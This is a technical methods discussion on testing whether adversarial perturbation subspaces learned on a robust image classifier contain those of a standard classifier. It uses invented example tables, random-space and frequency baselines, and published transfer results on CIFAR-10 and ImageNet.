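The four attacks should share the norm, ε, the number of steps and restarts, and the rule for choosing target labels. The two learning runs should use the same images. It also helps if s and r have the same architecture, because the preliminary experiments that Frecon and colleagues mention suggest that the learned patterns depend on it. Otherwise a difference between V(s) and V(r) could come from the architecture rather than adversarial training.

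Each row of the table uses the test images that its own model classifies correctly. The two sets differ, but this does not affect comparisons within a row, which are the ones that test containment. Comparisons between rows should use only the images that both models classify correctly.

A third column gives each model's success rate under an unrestricted attack. Any perturbation that fools the model in a restricted attack is also within the budget, so its image counts as a success in this column even if the unrestricted attack missed it. Dividing a restricted attack's success rate by the model's unrestricted rate gives the share of vulnerable images that can be fooled within the restricted space, which never exceeds 100%.

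### Reading an example

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Model under attack | Inside V(s) | Inside V(r) | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model s | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Robust model r | 8% | 35% | 50% |

Attacks restricted to the robust model's space fool the standard model on 90/98, or about 92%, of the images on which any attack fools it. That supports attack containment if the experimenter set the threshold at 90%. A 95% threshold would be missed whatever the unrestricted attack's success rate, because that rate can't be lower than the 95% that attacks inside V(s) achieve, so the share could be at most 90/95, or 94.7%.

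In the other direction, attacks within the standard model's space, V(s), succeed on only 8/50 (16%) of the images on which the robust model is vulnerable, compared with 70% for attacks within the robust model's own space, V(r). So V(r) is useful against both models, while V(s) is useful mainly against the standard one. Someone might loosely call V(s) a subset of V(r) on this basis.

However, the literal subset relation fails if the optimiser is good. Span containment requires that the values in the standard model's row not fall from left to right, but they fall from 95% to 90%.

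Comparing the attacks image by image is more informative than comparing their totals. If V(r) contained V(s), every image on which an attack succeeds inside V(s) would also have a fooling perturbation inside V(r). Suppose the standard model's row comes from 1,000 images, with 950 successes inside V(s) and 900 inside V(r). Suppose also that both attacks succeed on 880 images, only the attack inside V(s) succeeds on 70, and only the attack inside V(r) succeeds on 20. Each of the 70 images is then a counterexample to span containment, unless the search inside V(r) missed a fooling perturbation.

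A row can also rise when there are counterexamples. If 40 images were vulnerable only inside V(s) and 60 only inside V(r), the total would rise by 20 and the table would look compatible with nesting, even though the 40 images are counterexamples.

One genuine counterexample is enough to disprove containment, so failed searches are a bigger concern than sampling error. The experimenter can estimate how often searches fail by repeating the attack inside V(s) from new starting points. If a repeat run misses 10 of the 950 known successes, failures at that rate would explain only a small part of the 70. But the search inside V(r) may be harder, because those directions were not fitted to s. For the 70 images, the experimenter should therefore start the search from the closest match in V(r) to the known fooling perturbation.

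Testing at a single ε can also miss evidence against containment. Suppose fooling the model on an image takes a budget of at least 2/255 inside V(s) and 5/255 inside V(r). At ε = 8/255, the image counts as a success in both cells. But V(r) can't contain V(s), because then the perturbation that works at 2/255 would also be available in V(r). Recording the smallest successful budget for each image and space is a stricter test, and it remains useful when the standard model is so easy to fool that both its cells are near 100%.

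The robust model's row may depend even more on ε. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) plots the loss of six VGGNet13 networks around one image along two adversarial directions, one computed from an unprotected network and the other from the network being plotted. A network trained with virtual adversarial training (VAT) still had a region of high loss, but it was further from the image than the unprotected network's, so a larger ε was enough to fool it. A network trained on PGD perturbations had a much flatter loss.

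In a cross-attack, a robust model like the VAT network might withstand nearly every attack inside V(s) at one budget but fail often at twice that budget. A low success rate such as 8% could then mean either that V(s) lacks directions that fool the model or that the budget was too small. The plots cover a single image, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

The 90% in the standard model's row is also a figure to interpret with caution. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) derives lower bounds on how often perturbations from any subspace fool a binary classifier. These bounds depend on the classifier's margin, roughly the distance from an image to the decision boundary. A standard model with small margins may be easy to fool inside many spaces, so the 90% means little without a comparison with random spaces of the same dimension.

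### Recomputed coefficients and reused perturbations

A cross-attack and a transfer test can give opposite results on the same image. Suppose the space has only one direction, d, and the robust model's prediction changes when the coefficient of d reaches +0.9, while the standard model's changes when it falls to −0.3. The perturbation computed on the robust model, 0.9·d, fails to transfer because it has the wrong sign for the standard model. A cross-attack succeeds because it recomputes the coefficient for the standard model and finds −0.3, even though no single perturbation along d fools both models.

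Most published transfer figures come from perturbations made for one model and applied unchanged to another. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), for example, trained a generator network against the classifier VGG-19 and used it to perturb 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Another classifier, ResNet-101, had an error rate of 61.2% on the altered images, only 5.4% lower than VGG-19's. The perturbations were not refitted to ResNet-101, so this is stronger evidence of shared weaknesses than a cross-attack with the same success rate would be. But the comparison is between architectures, so it doesn't settle whether attacks transfer between standard and robust models.

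The same study trained a generator against three classifiers at once, using a weighted sum of their losses. An experimenter could similarly learn a single space on s and r together, with as many directions as V(r). If attacks inside this joint space succeeded on, say, 94% of images for s and 35% for r, compared with 90% and 35% inside V(r), then V(r) would lack directions that help against s. A space of the same size could have included them without lowering the success rate against r.

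Reusing only the perturbations that fooled the robust model could make the transfer rate much higher than it would be on the full set of images. In the invented table, this selection keeps 35% of the images, which may lie close to decision boundaries and be easy targets for any attack. The cross-attack avoids this problem because it computes a new perturbation for every image.

The two tests also correspond to different threats. An attacker can reuse a perturbation without any access to the target, but recomputing coefficients requires the target's gradients or enough queries to estimate them. A small space reduces the number of queries needed. Trying a small step up and a small step down for each of 100 coefficients takes 200 queries, compared with 6,144 for all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. A space that works on many models could therefore help an attacker with limited access even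 if no perturbation computed on one model transfers to another.

### The published findings

Liu and Canu base their "model-agnostic" and subset claims on experiments with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also take these experiments as evidence that the adversarial space exists, embedded in the much larger space of all images. Their abstract doesn't give the success rates, the networks, the source of the robust models, the norm, the budget or the number of directions in each space. The findings are therefore Liu and Canu's claims, unchecked against figures, and the abstract provides no values for any of the four cells.

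Together, the model-agnostic claim and the subset claim constrain the results in the table. If "model-agnostic" covers robust models, attacks on r inside V(s) should succeed on a large share of the images on which r is vulnerable. If V(s) is a proper subset of V(r), meaning that V(r) has further directions useful against r, those attacks should still succeed less often than attacks inside V(r).

With an unrestricted rate of 50%, a pair such as 30% and 35% would satisfy both expectations. The invented table's 8% and 35% would fit the subset claim's asymmetry but would be hard to call model-agnostic. Liu and Canu may have tested the first claim only across standard networks of different architectures, in which case it would not constrain the robust model's row. The success rate against r inside V(s) is therefore the most useful single figure for interpreting their two claims together.

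The title of their paper calls the space itself transferable, which suggests reusing directions more than reusing finished perturbations.

Because Liu and Canu use a greedy algorithm, it is also important to check that the learning runs on s and r were independent. If the run on r started from the directions in V(s) and added more, V(r) would contain V(s) by construction, and we would learn nothing about the models from the subset relation. Nothing in the abstract suggests that they did this.

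The same property lets an experimenter test whether V(r) is complete for the standard model s. The experimenter continues the greedy algorithm from V(r), now on s, and measures how much the new directions raise the attack's success rate. If ten more directions raise it from 90% to 97%, V(r) was missing directions to which s is vulnerable. If they add almost nothing and the unrestricted attack's success rate is also close to 90%, V(r) was already nearly complete for s. The evaluation must again use unseen images.

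The abstract of Patracone and colleagues' LIMANS paper doesn't directly support the subset claim. It reports good transfer, but gives no rates and doesn't compare a standard model with a robust one. It mentions "robust adversarial attacks", but "robust" there describes the attacks, not the classifiers. Good transfer would make it more plausible that models share some adversarial examples, but it wouldn't show that the sharing is asymmetric, as "subset" implies.

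### Measuring the spaces directly

Principal angles are the standard tool for comparing two subspaces, and computing them requires no attack. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in V(s) and any direction in V(r). Each later angle is defined the same way, but uses only directions in each space that are perpendicular to those already chosen in that space. There are as many principal angles as the smaller space has dimensions.

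For example, a floor and a ramp that rises from it at 20° share the horizontal line where they meet, so the first angle between them is 0° and the second is 20°.

For learned spaces, let Q(s) and Q(r) be matrices whose columns form orthonormal bases of V(s) and V(r). The singular values of Q(r)ᵀQ(s) are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces. If V(r) has at least as many dimensions as V(s), then V(s) ⊆ V(r) exactly when every angle is zero.

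Suppose V(s) has three dimensions and its angles to a larger V(r) are 0°, 10° and 80°. One direction of V(s) lies in V(r), another nearly does, and the third is almost perpendicular to it. The squared cosines of these angles are 1, 0.97 and 0.03, which average 0.67. Projecting a random vector of V(s) onto V(r) therefore preserves two thirds of its squared length on average.

This average treats every direction of V(s) as equally important, although attacks may use some far more than others. A projection test corrects for that by starting from perturbations that actually fool the standard model. For each such perturbation δ, before clipping, the experimenter computes

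ρ = ‖Q(r)Q(r)ᵀδ‖² / ‖δ‖²,

the share of its squared length that survives projection onto V(r). A value of 1 means that δ lies in V(r), and a value of 0 means that it is perpendicular to V(r).

In the three-dimensional example, suppose a perturbation has 80% of its squared length along the direction at 0°, 15% along the one at 10° and 5% along the one at 80°. Then ρ is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or about 0.95. Swapping the 80% and the 5% lowers ρ to about 0.22. The principal angles are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether a standard model's attacks lie mostly inside V(r) or mostly outside it.

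A high ρ doesn't guarantee that the part of δ inside V(r) fools the standard model. δ is the sum of this part, p, and a part q that is perpendicular to V(r). Near the image, the effect of δ on the classifier's scores is roughly the sum of the effects of p and q. With ρ = 0.95 and δ of length 1, p has length 0.97 and q has length 0.22. If the scores respond 20 times as strongly per unit of length to q as to p, q contributes about 82% of the total effect. The experimenter should therefore run the standard model on x + p and x + q separately.

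Attack containment can also hold where span containment fails badly. With ρ = 0.22, p has about 47% of the original perturbation's length. If the budget allows, an attacker could scale p up by a factor of 2.1 to restore that length, and the result might fool the model. If it did, attack containment would hold on this image despite the low ρ.

The same projection can be applied to perturbations from an unrestricted PGD attack on s. PGD can use all 3,072 dimensions, so even V(s) will usually preserve only part of each perturbation. The share that V(r) preserves is therefore best compared with the share that V(s) preserves. If V(s) preserves 30% of the squared length and V(r) preserves 28%, the robust model's space captures the standard model's attacks almost as well as the standard model's own space does. A random 100-dimensional space would preserve about 3% on average.

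For ℓ∞ attacks, all these measurements should use the combinations before clipping, because clipping can move them far outside the span. The experimenter can separately compare the clipped perturbations, which are what the model receives. For each clipped perturbation from V(s), this means searching for the coefficients that bring a clipped combination from V(r) closest to it. This search may stop at a poor match, and it is harder than a projection because clipping rules out an exact least-squares solution.

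Neither Liu and Canu nor Patracone and colleagues mention principal angles or a projection test in their abstracts. Liu and Canu may therefore base the word "subset" on either a geometric comparison of the directions or the pattern of attack success. The word can be read literally only if all the principal angles are small, judged against the angles between repeated runs on the standard model.

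## Checking that success is not due to dimension or to an easy target

Liu and Canu may be using "subset" to describe a pattern of attack success. If so, the pattern needs checking, because attacks inside the robust model's space can fool a standard model even when the two spaces share no direction. A space with enough dimensions will usually contain some directions that fool any given model. Images also lie close to a standard model's decision boundaries, so even a perturbation in a poorly chosen direction may fool it. And if robust models' perturbations are smoother than those of standard models, smooth patterns might fool the standard model even when they don't come from a robust one.

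### What a random space can do

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image x "light" when f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ − b is positive and "dark" otherwise, where w has length 1. If x is labeled light, f(x) is its distance m to the decision boundary. An attacker who can change x by any vector of ℓ2 norm at most ε moves it in the direction −w and succeeds if ε is at least m.

An attacker confined to a space V usually cannot move along w. The best available direction is Pw, the projection of w onto V, and a step of length ε along it brings the image closer to the boundary by ε‖Pw‖. We call this distance the reach of the attack. The reach is ε if V contains w, and zero if V is perpendicular to w, however large ε is.

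Now let V be a random k-dimensional space in d dimensions. Projecting a fixed w onto a random space is equivalent to projecting a random vector of length 1 onto the first k coordinates. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the first k add up to k/d on average. The length of Pw is therefore close to √(k/d), which gives

reach ≈ ε · √(k/d), and success when k ≥ d · (m/ε)².

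For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. With ε = 0.5 and a boundary at distance 0.1, which is typical of an easily fooled model, the attacker needs about 123 random directions. At distance 0.4, four times as far, the attacker needs about 1,970, sixteen times as many. A random space of a few hundred dimensions would thus fool the model with the nearer boundary but not the other, even though the space was learned from neither model.

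The formula describes a typical random space, so with exactly 123 directions the attack works only about half the time. Dohmatob and colleagues guarantee that, for any t below √(k/d), the length of Pw is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−t²d/2). With t = 0.05 and d = 3,072, that probability is about 96%. To have this guarantee at distance 0.1, an attacker needs √(k/d) = 0.25, which means 192 directions.

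They also work out a case where the images follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the boundary passes through the centre, and the attacker has √d random directions and a budget of d^¼. With d = 10,000, that means 100 directions and a budget of 10, while a typical image has length 100. The attack fools the classifier on at least 68% of the images on the positive side.

Neural networks may be close enough to linear over the length of an attack for the formula to be useful. The attack in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) depends on this. It chooses which wrong class to aim for by dividing each class's confidence by the norm of that class's row in the Jacobian, a rule that comes from the analysis of linear classifiers. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it had a higher success rate than AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, against several robust models from the public benchmark RobustBench.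 This is indirect evidence that the approximation is useful for robust networks, where one might have doubted it most.

### Measured success in random spaces

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested how an attack's success depends on the dimension of the space it searches. They ran PGD inside random spaces against a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They drew a new space for each image. In some experiments, they did this by picking pixel values at random and letting the attack change only those. The ImageNet runs used 10,000 validation images, each with 150,528 pixel values.

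They then plotted success against the budget, with one curve for each dimension. The curves looked different until they rescaled the budget, and then they nearly coincided. Success depended on the single quantity

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here X is the whole image space and p is the norm that limits the perturbation. For the ℓ2 norm, q is 2, which gives the square root derived above. For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1, so the reach shrinks in direct proportion to the dimension. This is because an ℓ∞ attacker on a linear classifier moves every number by ε in the helpful direction and gains ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With access to a random tenth of the numbers, the attacker gains about a tenth as much.

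Godfrey and colleagues found that success fell markedly only once the space had less than about 10% of the dimensions, or about 307 directions on CIFAR-10. This figure depends on the size of the budget. If the full budget is many times larger than most images require, an attacker can lose most of the budget's effect and still succeed. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a black-box attack on ImageNet that succeeds more than 98.6% of the time after changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates, about 1% of the total.

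The ℓ∞ result doesn't transfer directly to learned spaces, because its derivation requires V to consist of individual pixel values. A learned direction usually changes nearly all the numbers at once, and Liu and Canu's method also applies a non-linear projection. If the weights w of a linear classifier follow a bell curve, an attacker can project them onto a random space of dense directions and change each pixel value by +ε or −ε according to the sign of Pw. These signs agree with those of w slightly more often than chance, so the attack keeps about √(k/d) of the unrestricted reach. With 100 directions on CIFAR-10, this is 18%, compared with 3.3% for an attack on 100 randomly chosen pixel values. Using random pixels as the baseline for a dense learned space would therefore make the baseline more than five times too weak.

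Dimension matters less on ImageNet if the learned spaces are about the same size as on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 attack restricted to 100 random directions keeps only 2.6% of its reach on ImageNet, and keeping 20% takes about 6,000 directions. So if V(r) had 100 directions and worked well against standard ImageNet models, chance overlap would be a much less likely explanation than on CIFAR-10. The abstract of Liu and Canu mentions no comparison with random spaces on either dataset.

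### Reading a success rate as alignment and distance

A success rate inside a space combines two things that the experimenter would like to know separately. One is the alignment of the space with the model, meaning the share α of the gradient's length that survives projection onto the space. The other is the distribution of distances between images and the boundary. For a linear classifier and an ℓ2 budget,

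success rate = share of images with m ≤ α · ε.

Suppose 90% of the images the standard model classifies correctly lie within 0.09 of its boundary. At ε = 0.5, an alignment of 0.18 is then enough for a 90% success rate, and a random 100-dimensional space provides that alignment. In this case, a 90% success rate inside V(r), as in the invented two-by-two table, would not be evidence about what V(r) contains.

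Dohmatob and colleagues extend this relation to curved boundaries. They replace the distance by the margin, which is the classifier's score divided by the length of its gradient, and let α vary between images. If the alignment is at least α on all but a share δ of the images, and the gradient changes slowly enough from point to point, the success rate is at least

(share of images with margin ≤ α · ε / 2) − δ,

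provided that the budget isn't too large and the gradients aren't too small. The factor of 2 covers the bending of the boundary. For classifiers whose gradient hardly changes within the budget, the bound loses less. They also prove an upper bound for cases such as linear classifiers, in which the region the attacker wants to reach is convex. If the alignment never exceeds α, the success rate can't exceed the share of images with margins up to α · ε.

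The budget is limited because, if the attacker's goal is a ball and the image lies outside it, a plane through the image may miss the ball entirely. A small step within the plane can still bring the image closer to the ball, but no step within the plane, however long, can reach it.

The theory covers two-class classifiers and, among neural networks, only those whose weights stay close to their random starting values. For fully trained networks, the evidence is experimental. Dohmatob and colleagues ran PGD inside random spaces on a LeNet that told the digit 0 from the digit 8, and on a ResNet for CIFAR-10. The measured fooling rates stayed above the predicted lower bounds, often by a visible gap. The fooling rate was only slightly lower on an adversarially trained LeNet. Attacks confined to a random space may therefore also fool a robust model, so the robust model's row of the table needs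 a random baseline as much as the standard model's does.

Spaces built from a model's gradients are much better aligned than random ones. Dohmatob and colleagues collect the gradient directions from many images, compute their covariance matrix and take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If those eigenvalues add up to s, the alignment of the space they span is below α on at most a share (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the images, for any α below √s. With s = 0.7 and α = 0.5, at least 60% of images keep half of the full reach, whereas a random 100-dimensional space keeps 18% of it. In their experiments with 1,000 images, one eigenvalue was far larger than the others, and the rate at which its eigenvector alone fooled the networks rose quickly with the budget.

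The projection test also works on gradients, where its result does not depend on how easy the target is. The experimenter projects the standard model's gradient at each test image onto V(r) and measures the share of squared length that remains. On CIFAR-10, a random 100-dimensional space keeps 3%. If V(r) also keeps 3%, its attacks on the standard model succeed because the model is fragile. If V(r) keeps 30%, it captures ten times as much of the standard model's sensitivity as a random space would, though 70% still lies outside it.

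### An easy target without containment

The pattern in the two-by-two table can be misleading even when the spaces do overlap. For example, suppose the standard and robust classifiers are both linear, and each learned space is the line along its classifier's w. The cosine of the angle between the lines is 0.3. The image is 0.1 from the standard classifier's boundary and 0.4 from the robust one's, and the budget is 0.5.

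| Classifier | Distance to boundary | Reach along V(s) | Reach along V(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Robust | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

A push of 0.5 along either classifier's own line fools that classifier. Along the robust line, the push also moves the image 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 towards the standard boundary, which is more than the 0.1 required. Along the standard line, it moves the image 0.15 towards the robust boundary, which is less than the 0.4 required. So a push along the robust line fools both classifiers, while a push along the standard line fools only the standard one. The lines are about 73° apart and neither contains the other, although the successes and failures alone might suggest that the robust space includes the standard one and more.

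The cosine in this example is 0.3 from either side, so all the asymmetry comes from the distances. The same pattern appears for any cosine between 0.2 and 0.8 (angles between about 37° and 78°), so the example needs no careful tuning.

Two unrelated lines in 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates that the classifiers have something in common. It does not establish a one-way relation between them.

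The smallest budget that works in each space shows the symmetry. Attacking the standard classifier takes a budget of 0.1 along its own line and 0.33 along the robust classifier's line, a ratio of 0.3. Attacking the robust classifier takes 0.4 along its own line and 1.33 along the standard classifier's line, also a ratio of 0.3. If V(r) contained V(s), the standard classifier's ratio would be at least 1. For curved boundaries, the ratio won't exactly cancel the difference in distance, but it will usually be a fairer measure than the success rate at one fixed ε.

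A measurement by Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, gives an idea of how closely a perturbation must align with an attack to fool a real standard network. Rossolini takes a successful attack's direction v, adds κ·v to random Gaussian noise, and rescales the sum to the attack's original size. At κ = 0 the perturbation is pure noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. The share of these perturbations that fool the network shows whether v points into a broad or narrow region of errors. In D dimensions, the cosine between the perturbation and v is about κ/√(D + κ²).

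On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-32 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, PGD with 20 steps fooled the network on 99.9% of images. The blends succeeded 25% of the time on average at κ = 18, where the formula gives a cosine of 0.31, and 6.3% of the time at κ of about 7, where the cosine is 0.13. A mostly random perturbation, with a cosine of only 0.3 to a good attack, can therefore still fool a standard network fairly often. The two-line example used the same budget and nearly the same cosine, so its assumptions are realistic for some images.

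The blends are drawn at random, whereas a cross-attack optimises its coefficients, so it would probably succeed more than 25% of the time in a space with this much overlap. But the result depends on the norm and the attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, PGD fooled the same network on every image, but its blends needed κ = 44 to reach 25%, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.62 by the same formula. The single-step attack FGSM fooled the network on only 73.7% of images, yet its blends needed only κ = 17, so a higher success rate did not mean that the attack had found a broader weakness.

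Some images are also easier to attack than others. On ImageNet, Rossolini found that at low κ the vulnerable images were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence. High-confidence images became vulnerable in large numbers only when the blend was strongly directed. An experimenter could therefore report cross-attack results separately for high-confidence and low-confidence images. If attacks inside V(r) fool the standard model mainly on images it classified with low confidence, their success is little evidence of which directions V(r) contains.

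### Smoother and more regular perturbations

Learned directions are not random, and they may fool a standard model for a reason unrelated to its own adversarial space. Suppose that robust networks respond mainly to large, smooth patterns, and that standard networks respond to both those patterns and fine texture. V(r) would then consist of smooth patterns. These would fool a standard model whose decision boundaries lie close to its inputs, as would smooth patterns from any other source. V(r) would still be useful for attacking the standard model, but an experimenter could build an equally useful space without training a robust model.

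The available evidence concerns regularity more than smoothness. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard training and another with adversarial training. They attacked both with PGD and found that a linear classifier recovered the images' labels substantially better from the robust network's perturbations than from the standard network's. Varying the number of PGD steps from 5 to 100 made little difference.

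The robust network's perturbations for, say, trucks therefore have more in common with one another, or differ more clearly from those for other classes. That should help an algorithm that looks for shared directions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the result comes from the adversarially trained network's higher training loss rather than from smoothness. Its predictions are less certain, so the error signal at the last layer is larger, and the attack's gradient carries that signal back to the image. They had seen a similar effect in standard networks. Raising the softmax temperature, which makes the predicted probabilities more even, made the perturbations easier to separate without changing the weights. On CIFAR-100 the difference between the two networks disappeared because the linear classifier, which had ten times as many parameters there, fitted both networks' perturbations perfectly.

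If that explanation is right, the regularity could come from the loss function as much as from the model. An experimenter can test this by learning V(s) again at a higher temperature. If the new space is much more regular and works better on both models, the original comparison was unfair to the standard model's space.

Perturbations can also be easy to separate without lying in a small space. Suppose each perturbation were the sum of a class pattern of length 0.1 and irregular noise of length 1, perpendicular to all the class patterns. A linear classifier could then identify the label of every perturbation without error, even though the ten class patterns together would account for only about 1% of the squared length. This is one way to reconcile the CIFAR-10 result with the MNIST finding in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, where the perturbations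 of adversarially trained models did not fit into a small subspace.

Smoothness itself needs to be measured by frequency. The discrete cosine transform writes each colour channel of an image as a sum of wave patterns, from a uniform tint (the lowest frequency) through slow gradients to pixel-by-pixel checkerboards (the highest). In a CIFAR-10 image, the 6 × 6 lowest-frequency waves in each of the three channels span a 108-dimensional space. Constructing this space requires no learning and no model.

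Dohmatob and colleagues count searches in low-frequency spaces among the attack heuristics that work well in practice, and Godfrey and colleagues list studies of low, intermediate and high frequencies. Neither group measures how standard and robust models differ across frequency bands, so the idea that smoothness explains the success of V(r) remains a hypothesis.

V(r) could beat every random space by a wide margin and still be no better than a low-frequency space made of cosine waves. For example, suppose the low-frequency space contains 20% of the squared length of a standard model's gradient. At ε = 0.5, an attack inside it has a reach of 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.22, while a random space of 108 dimensions has a reach of about 0.09.

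The experimenter can test this by restricting the attack to one frequency band at a time and finding the smallest budget that fools each model. If low-frequency attacks fool the standard model at about the same budget as attacks inside V(r), smoothness is enough to explain why the attacks inside V(r) succeed. If attacks inside V(r) need only half that budget, V(r) contains something more specific than smoothness.

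### Controls for a convincing test

If an attack restricted to V(r) succeeds against the standard model, an experimenter should run the same attack inside several other spaces of the same dimension, not counting redundant directions, before drawing conclusions. The following results for 100-dimensional spaces are invented, and the first two rows repeat the earlier example.

| Space | Success on standard model s | Success on robust model r |
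|---|---|---|
| V(s) | 95% | 8% |
| V(r) | 90% | 35% |
| Learned on a second standard model | 91% | 9% |
| Low-frequency waves | 70% | 10% |
| Random directions | 40% | 3% |

The random space controls for dimension. Here, attacks within it already fool the standard model on 40% of images, so only the remaining 50 points of the 90% success rate in V(r) depend on which directions V(r) contains. The attacker must optimise the coefficients as carefully in the random space as in V(r). Adding random noise of the same size as the attack is a much weaker baseline. Rossolini tried up to 700,000 noise samples per image and still fooled a ResNet-50 far less often than adversarial attacks did, except at large budgets. In the linear formula, noise is weaker because the best of 700,000 random directions in 3,072 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.09 with w, compared with about 0.18 for the best direction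 in a single random 100-dimensional space.

The low-frequency space accounts for smoothness, and in this example it explains another 30 points. A scrambled copy of V(r) would be a closer match. To make one, the experimenter takes the Fourier transform of each learned direction, keeps the strength of every wave and shifts the waves to random positions. The new directions are exactly as smooth as the old ones, but their shapes don't come from any model. If they work as well as V(r), the learned shapes contribute nothing beyond smoothness.

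The second standard model serves as a control, with the same architecture and training data as s but different random starting weights. Its space fools s on 91% of images, compared with 90% for V(r). Attack containment may well hold for V(r), but it holds equally for the space of an ordinary model, so adversarial training has not made V(r) any better at containing attacks on s. If the second standard model's space had fooled s on only 75% of images, the 15-point difference would have been evidence that V(r) covers weaknesses of s that another standard model's space misses.

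A shared ε is enough to compare spaces on one model. To compare the two models, the experimenter should also repeat the test at budgets of equal difficulty, such as those at which each model's own space gives a 50% success rate. In the two-line example, setting each budget to 1.25 times the distance to the boundary gives 0.125 for the standard classifier and 0.5 for the robust one. Each classifier can then be fooled along its own line but not along the other's, so the apparent subset relation disappears. If perturbations in V(r) still fool s at such budgets while those in V(s) fail to fool r, then s being an easy target is no longer a good explanation.

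The experiment needs several seeds because much of the procedure is random. A handful of draws is enough for random spaces, which vary little. With 100 directions on CIFAR-10, the cosine between a fixed w and the space is about 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. Learned spaces may vary much more, especially if the experimenter also retrains the classifier, which changes its boundaries. The experimenter should train several standard and several robust models, learn more than one space on each, and report the spread between models. Testing one pair of models on 10,000 images gives a precise success rate for that pair, but it is still a sample of one for any claim about adversarial training.

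## Comparing with transferred attacks and dimension counts

A proper test of the containment claim needs several robust models. Researchers who study transfer have trained families of them, keeping the architecture fixed and raising the perturbation budget used in training from zero to a large value. They computed ordinary perturbations on each network and counted how often those fooled other networks, but they did not learn adversarial spaces. Slightly robust models were good sources of attacks on standard models, but strongly robust ones were worse. The result for strongly robust models is not what one might expect if a robust model's adversarial directions include those of standard models.

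### Transfer from robust sources

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ten ResNet50 networks for ImageNet, one standard and nine adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. The study used each source network to compute perturbations for 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Each perturbation targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, and an attack succeeded only if the network it was transferred to predicted that class, which is much harder than causing just any error.

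The table gives success rates in percent for six of the networks they attacked, none of them adversarially trained. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, without using ImageNet's labels.

| Network under attack | Standard source | Source trained at ε = 0.1 | Source trained at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
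| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

A training budget of ε = 0.1 is tiny compared with the attack, which can reach an ℓ2 length of about 24 (16/255 × √150,528 ≈ 24.3). Yet training the source at this budget nearly doubled the success rate on VGG16 and quadrupled it on ResNet50V2. At ε = 1, the source was worse than at 0.1 against all eight convolutional networks in the comparison, and worse than the standard source against DenseNet121 and NASNetLarge. Springer and colleagues report that success keeps falling above ε = 1. Transformers follow the same pattern but peak at a larger training budget.

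The position of the peak also depends on the attack. The figures above come from an attack that directly raises the score of the chosen class. When Springer and colleagues used the more common cross-entropy loss, the source trained at ε = 1 beat the one trained at 0.1 on eight of ten networks, with 69.3% against 59.4% on VGG16. So "slightly robust" covers at least a tenfold range of ε.

In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues altered an image until the source's last hidden layer responded to it much as it responds to an unrelated picture. They then ran both pictures through another network and measured the cosine between its two responses, averaged over 9,900 pairs. A high cosine means that the alteration changed both networks' responses in the same way. For VGG16, the cosine was 0.333 with a standard source, 0.528 with a source trained at ε = 0.1, and 0.333 again at ε = 5. At ε =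 5, the cosine was below its value with a standard source for six of the other seven convolutional networks, and slightly above it for the four transformers, including CLIP.

On CIFAR-10 the rise was smaller and the fall came sooner. For all ten networks, the cosine peaked at training budgets of 0.03 to 0.05 and was below the standard source's value at ε = 1. Part of this shift comes from the difference in image size. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 allows the same average change per value as a budget of 7 on ImageNet.

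*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same rise and fall with untargeted attacks, which are closer to the definition of attack containment. The sources were a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with each version trained from three random seeds. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, a slightly robust source raised the success rate on VGG16 from 71.4% to 82.7%. On DenseNet121 it made almost no difference at 8/255 (93.0% and 92.2%) and lowered the rate from 70.7% to 65.3% at 4/255. The gains were larger on ImageNette, where the success rate on MobileNetV2 rose from 18.3% to 59.3% at 8/255.

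They also sent the ImageNette perturbations to three commercial image-recognition services, whose models they knew nothing about. The table gives untargeted success in percent.

| Source | AWS, 8/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | AWS, 16/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 30.0 | 18.6 | 13.4 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| Trained at ε = 1 | 9.6 | 38.2 | 35.0 | 24.0 | 60.4 | 82.6 |
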